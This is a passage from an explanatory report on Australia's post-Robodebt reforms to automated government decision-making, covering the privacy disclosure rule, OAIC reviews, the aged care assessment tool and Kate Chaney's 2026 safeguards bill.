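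The volume of work makes this more likely. If an official needed two hours to check each case properly, Robodebt's 20,000 notices a week would take 40,000 hours to check, the full working week of more than 1,000 people. A government that automated the work to save money would be reluctant to employ that many. If it employed a tenth as many, each would have about 12 minutes per case, enough to approve a debt but hardly enough to obtain pay records. A law that requires human oversight would therefore need to address time and access to evidence as well as authority.

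The department also considered giving officials a power to replace a computer's decision with their own. It described three versions:

- an official could replace a wrong decision with the only one that the facts and the law allow
- where the law allows more than one outcome, an official could choose a preferable one
- an official could change a decision only in certain circumstances, such as when the new outcome is better for the person

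Either the first or the third would have let an official cancel the $6,630 debt in the earlier example, but only if the official recognised that it was wrong. Someone told to treat averaging as proof might not have. Most existing laws do not oblige an agency to replace a decision when it finds an error. The department thought the framework could require officials to consider replacing it. It did not suggest that an official who found a faulty rule in one case should have to look for other people affected by it. Human Services had failed to do this after its tribunal losses.

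### The August 2025 summary

The department received 41 submissions and 20 survey responses, and held eight roundtables and three bilateral discussions. It published these totals in August 2025 in its summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. Its *Published responses* page has 36 responses, all from people and organisations that gave permission.

*Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024), the consultation page, also reports that the department spoke with 46 stakeholders. They included disability and welfare groups, legal aid commissions, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander legal services, business organisations, employee organisations and academics. The page identifies most participants only by category, so it does not show whether Digital Rights Watch attended a roundtable.

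The survey respondents strongly supported safeguards. Eighteen of the 20 said it was very important to be able to ask for a review, and the other two did not answer. Seventeen said it was very important that a person could fix an error. Half wanted stricter rules for ADM than for human decisions, 40 per cent wanted the same rules, and nobody wanted weaker ones. Four of the six people who described an experience with ADM said it was negative or very negative. But 20 people who chose to fill in a government survey cannot represent the Australian public, and one different answer would shift a result for the whole group by five percentage points.

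Eleven respondents thought agencies should be able to adapt the rules to their own needs or those of the public, while only seven wanted every agency to follow the same rules. This result fits poorly with the purpose of the reform. The department still listed consistency across government as one of the things stakeholders cared about. However, it also based its themes on submissions and meetings, whose participants may have held different views.

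Those themes broadly match the options in the consultation paper. Respondents wanted clear explanations, notices of how far an agency has used ADM, checks before launch, human intervention at suitable stages, ongoing audits and information about how to seek review. They wanted exemptions from safeguards only in exceptional circumstances, such as national security, law enforcement or protecting people from harm.

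The summary is less useful for predicting what the government would do. The Attorney-General's Department did not report how many submissions supported each safeguard or where respondents disagreed. It mentioned monitoring and audits but did not say whether an independent body should carry them out, and it left enforcement powers out of its themes. It also left out publishing business rules for expert scrutiny, which the Royal Commission had recommended and the consultation paper had discussed. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, had praised the department for a "robust and thoughtful" paper and called a consistent framework imperative. In August 2025 the department was still considering the responses and had not committed to any of its options.

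## The privacy disclosure rule and the safeguards bill of 2026

Parliament passed a narrower rule on automated decisions while the Attorney-General's Department was considering its framework. Under the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, companies and government agencies must disclose certain uses of automated decision-making in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026.

### What triggers the disclosure

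Federal agencies, organisations with an annual turnover of more than $3 million and some others have to comply. According to the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), they must make a disclosure when three conditions hold:

- they have arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one
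- the decision "could reasonably be expected to significantly affect" a person's rights or interests
- the program uses personal information about that person

The disclosure rule covers decisions in someone's favour, refusals and failures to decide. An agency must disclose software even if it buys it from a contractor. The term "computer program" includes systems that follow simple fixed rules. Digital Rights Watch had warned that laws written only for AI would leave such systems out.

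When a human makes the final decision, the rule applies only if the program's output is a key factor in it. In an example from the OAIC, a spreadsheet formula scores callers to a domestic violence hotline, and staff rely on the scores to decide whom to help first. The rule applies there, but it would not if the formula only worked out a caller's age.

Robodebt would have met all three conditions. Averaging is as simple as working out an age, but the result determined whether the department claimed a debt. The Act's examples of decisions that may affect someone's rights include granting or refusing a benefit, but not claiming a debt for benefits already paid. Still, a $6,630 debt is significant to a person who was recently on welfare.

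The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* explains that the disclosure rule covers any decision made after it starts, even if the organisation collected the information before then.

### What people will learn

A privacy policy must state what kinds of personal information the programs use, which kinds of decisions they make alone, and which kinds they help a human make. The Department of Human Services could have satisfied this requirement by writing that its programs used tax and earnings records to identify overpayments and raise debts. The worker in the earlier example would have learned that a computer was involved, but not that it had divided $26,000 by 26.

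They would also have had to look for the policy. The OAIC acknowledges that the rule creates no duty to notify anyone, no right to request information and no right to contest a decision. People keep whatever review rights they have under other laws, and the OAIC hopes disclosure will help them work out when to use those rights. A welfare group could also use a privacy policy as a starting point for a freedom of information request.

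Western Australia's privacy law goes further. Since 1 July 2026, organisations it covers have had to tell people when they use ADM to make significant decisions about them, explain on request how they use it, and let people ask for human intervention. These duties resemble those Digital Rights Watch has wanted nationally, but they do not bind federal agencies such as the one that runs Centrelink.

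The OAIC had planned to publish guidance on the federal rule by September 2026. It published the guidance on 30 September (OAIC, *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making*, 2026), leaving organisations about ten weeks to prepare.

### What Digital Rights Watch asked for

Digital Rights Watch has taken part in consultations on the Privacy Act since a review of the Act began in 2020. Its submissions of March 2023 and October 2024 do not mention Robodebt. The earlier one, *Submission to the Attorney-General's Department on the 2022 Report* (2023), responded to the review's report and mentioned ADM only in passing, as one way that the trade in personal information can affect people's access to services such as housing and insurance. None of its 18 recommendations was specifically about automated decisions.

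Two of its broader positions were relevant, however. It supported all the new individual rights in the review, and warned that organisations might use the phrase "reasonable steps" to avoid honouring them. It also wanted the fair and reasonable test to cover every use of personal information, including uses that another law authorises. This matters for government data matching because agencies usually rely on a legal authority to share records.

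Digital Rights Watch's *Submission to the Attorney-General's Department* (2024), dated 11 October, was more direct. It addressed the bill that contained the disclosure rule and made three main criticisms of the bill's ADM provisions.

| Digital Rights Watch's concern in October 2024 | The law as passed |
|---|---|
| The threshold was unclear, so many organisations might decide that their systems fell below it. The government should supply factors or examples. | The Act gives three examples, covering benefits, contracts and access to significant services, but does not define "significantly" |
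| People had no right to request "meaningful information" about how automated decisions are made, which the Privacy Act review had proposed | No such right |
| People had no right to avoid decisions based solely on automation | No such right |

On the first point, the organisation recommended borrowing from European guidelines on the GDPR, whose examples include decisions about credit, health services, jobs and education. The OAIC drew on the same guidelines in its May 2026 issues paper. It lists more than 80 submissions on the paper, including one from Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, but none from Digital Rights Watch.

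Because of the other two gaps, the organisation predicted that people would find out about automated decisions but have no meaningful way to prevent them. This fairly describes the law as passed, although even that disclosure would have told people more than the early Robodebt letters did.

The government returned to privacy law in August 2026, when the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, announced draft legislation in the Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026). The draft includes a right to have personal information erased and a fair and reasonable test, which she described as a limit on what companies collect and how they use it. Digital Rights Watch had wanted the test to cover uses authorised by law as well. A test that doesn't cover them might not apply to a scheme like Robodebt.

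### How much agencies already disclose

In October 2025 the OAIC checked whether federal agencies were covering ADM in the information they must already publish under freedom of information law. It chose 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, then read what each had published and looked for signs of automation in outside sources.

Only four of the 23 agencies (17 per cent) disclosed that they used ADM in making decisions. Another two appeared likely to be using it but had not disclosed it. The OAIC could not identify any use by the remaining 17. Some of those agencies may never have used their authority, so the result does not prove that they were hiding anything. But a welfare recipient would have little chance of finding out whether an agency used ADM if the regulator could not.

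The OAIC recommended that agencies name the law that lets them automate, disclose whether they use that power, and describe every type of ADM they use, "from simple calculators to machine learning". It also wanted them to list the decisions involved, with examples, and publish their policies on when and how they use ADM. This is more than the new privacy rule requires them to disclose.

The review also shows that a duty to publish achieves little if agencies do not expect anyone to enforce it. The privacy rule has an advantage because the 2024 Act added it to section 13K of the Privacy Act, which sets penalties for certain breaches. The OAIC (2026) announced on 3 December that it had issued its first infringement and compliance notices under its new powers. Digital Rights Watch had welcomed infringement notices in 2024 because the regulator could issue them without going to court, but warned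 that they would work only if the OAIC had enough money.

### Aged care and disability support

A dispute over aged care has since revived many of the questions Robodebt raised. Kate Chaney, an independent MP from Western Australia, described the system in a March 2026 policy paper, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026). She wrote that an assessor examines an older person's needs and enters the findings into a program, which then determines the level of support. She expected the government to introduce a similar tool for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities.

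Chaney reported that neither the assessor nor a reviewer could override the program. People could ask for a review, which might take up to 90 days, but the reviewer could only reassess them and re-enter the information. In the NDIS, even the Administrative Review Tribunal would only be able to order a new assessment and another run of the program. Chaney relied on media reports and was campaigning for new legislation, so this account is not neutral.

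If she is right, this kind of review is weaker than the one Robodebt recipients had. The tribunal could reject averaging and order the department to use actual pay records. A reviewer who can only re-enter information can correct a mistake in the assessment but not one in the formula. Rerunning the Robodebt program with the same annual total would have produced the same $6,630 debt.

There is a reasonable case for limiting overrides, because two officials might treat people with the same recorded needs differently, which a program would not do. Chaney accepts that the tools may improve consistency and efficiency, and that they may follow fixed rules rather than use AI. She objects that experts and frontline staff have warned of wrong or unsuitable results that nobody can correct. She does not argue that the aged care tool is unlawful, so it is closer to the inaccurate but legal scheme that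 worries Carney.

In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), Kate Chaney MP said that the algorithm's decisions on aged care funding had been final "for the best part of a year". By September, after complaints, an Ombudsman investigation and what she called a Senate revolt, the government had allowed overrides, but only in aged care and only when a result was "clearly incorrect".

That test will catch obvious errors more easily than plausible ones. A Robodebt official looking only at an annual total would not have seen that the debt was clearly incorrect. The error became clear only when someone obtained the payslips.

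### Chaney's bill

Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 on 7 September, to set one standard for all federal agencies. She based it on her policy paper, in which she argues that existing policy leaves out most automated systems. The government's policy on responsible use of AI requires agencies to assess the impact of AI systems and name officials accountable for them. But it does not cover systems that follow fixed rules, such as Robodebt or, by her account, the aged care tool. The Ombudsman's guide covers them, but it is voluntary.

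*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), from the parliamentary tracker OPAX, has a machine-written summary of the bill's main provisions. The summary and Chaney's statement show how much further the bill would go than the privacy rule.

| Safeguard | Privacy rule | Chaney's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | Kinds of data and decisions, in each privacy policy | A public register of systems |
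| Check before launch | None | A risk assessment |
| Notice to the person affected | None | Yes |
| Explanation of the decision | None | Yes |
| Human override | None | Yes, for high-risk uses |
| Review | No new right | Yes, though accounts of its scope differ |
| Outside oversight | The OAIC | The Commonwealth Ombudsman |

The bill would prohibit unlawful automation and, with some exceptions, stop agencies from automating decisions that call for discretion. It would not give agencies any new power to automate. Neither ban would have added much in Robodebt's case. The scheme was already unlawful, and whether someone owes a debt is mainly a question of fact, so the limit on discretionary decisions would probably not have applied.

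The override could have helped more. Chaney's paper gives cancelling a Centrelink payment as an example of a high-risk decision, and raising a Robodebt debt would surely have qualified too. She wants a human to check such decisions and have the power to change them. This goes further than the aged care fix, because the official could change a result without finding it clearly incorrect. But human checks would be expensive for a scheme sending 20,000 notices a week.

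The bill's effect on review is less clear. Chaney promises "a fast, genuine right to review", while OPAX describes the bill as preserving avenues for review, which could mean little more than keeping existing rights. In her paper she wanted external reviewers to be able to remake high-risk decisions by hand. Without that power, someone challenging an aged care result could win a review and still be left with the result the program produced.

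Her paper also proposed publishing how each system works and the results of tests done before launch, with limited exceptions to protect trade secrets and stop people gaming the system. For Robodebt, this could have been the most useful proposal. If Human Services had been required to publish its 2014 comparison of averaged and hand-calculated debts, ministers would have found the scheme much harder to defend.

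Digital Rights Watch has made no known statement on the bill or the aged care tool. The bill would meet its requests for risk assessments and explanations, but Chaney's paper does not propose a right to opt out. The organisation had also wanted a regulator that could fine agencies and stop them from using a system, but OPAX mentions only review and audit functions for the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman accepted a false assurance about Robodebt in 2017, so these functions would need to come with a power to obtain documents. Chaney considers independent oversight one of the most important parts of her framework and wants the Ombudsman to have adequate funding and powers.

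As evidence of public support for reform, she cites a survey in her electorate of Curtin that drew 761 responses. More than 80 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with the government using automated systems to help make decisions, and nearly 80 per cent wanted mandatory rules in legislation. Because the survey covers only one electorate, it is weak evidence of what Australians in general think.

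The bill is unlikely to pass without government support. OPAX records no vote on it and no progress since Chaney introduced it. Of the five other bills OPAX lists under her name, four have dropped off the House's list of pending business and one is still pending.

### The government's own plan

The government intends to write its own rules. On 20 July 2026 it released a list of AI safety priorities, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The Attorney-General's Department announced that one priority was a framework, to be led by Rowland, "to better regulate" ADM within federal agencies. Researchers at the ADM+S Centre pointed out that the Royal Commission had recommended this three years earlier.

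The government had outlined its wider AI plans a few days earlier, on 15 July. Pearls and Irritations' *Australia's new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens* criticised that announcement for offering no right to know about an automated decision or contest it, and noted that legislation was not due until 2027. The list of 20 July promised a framework for fair, accurate and transparent decisions, but that promise does not give anyone those rights either.

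Industry Minister Tim Ayres said in The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules* that Rowland would work towards transparency and a clear code of practice for the whole public service, which suggests what form the framework might take. Agencies have had official principles for automated decisions since 2004, and these did not stop Robodebt, so much depends on whether Parliament makes the code binding.
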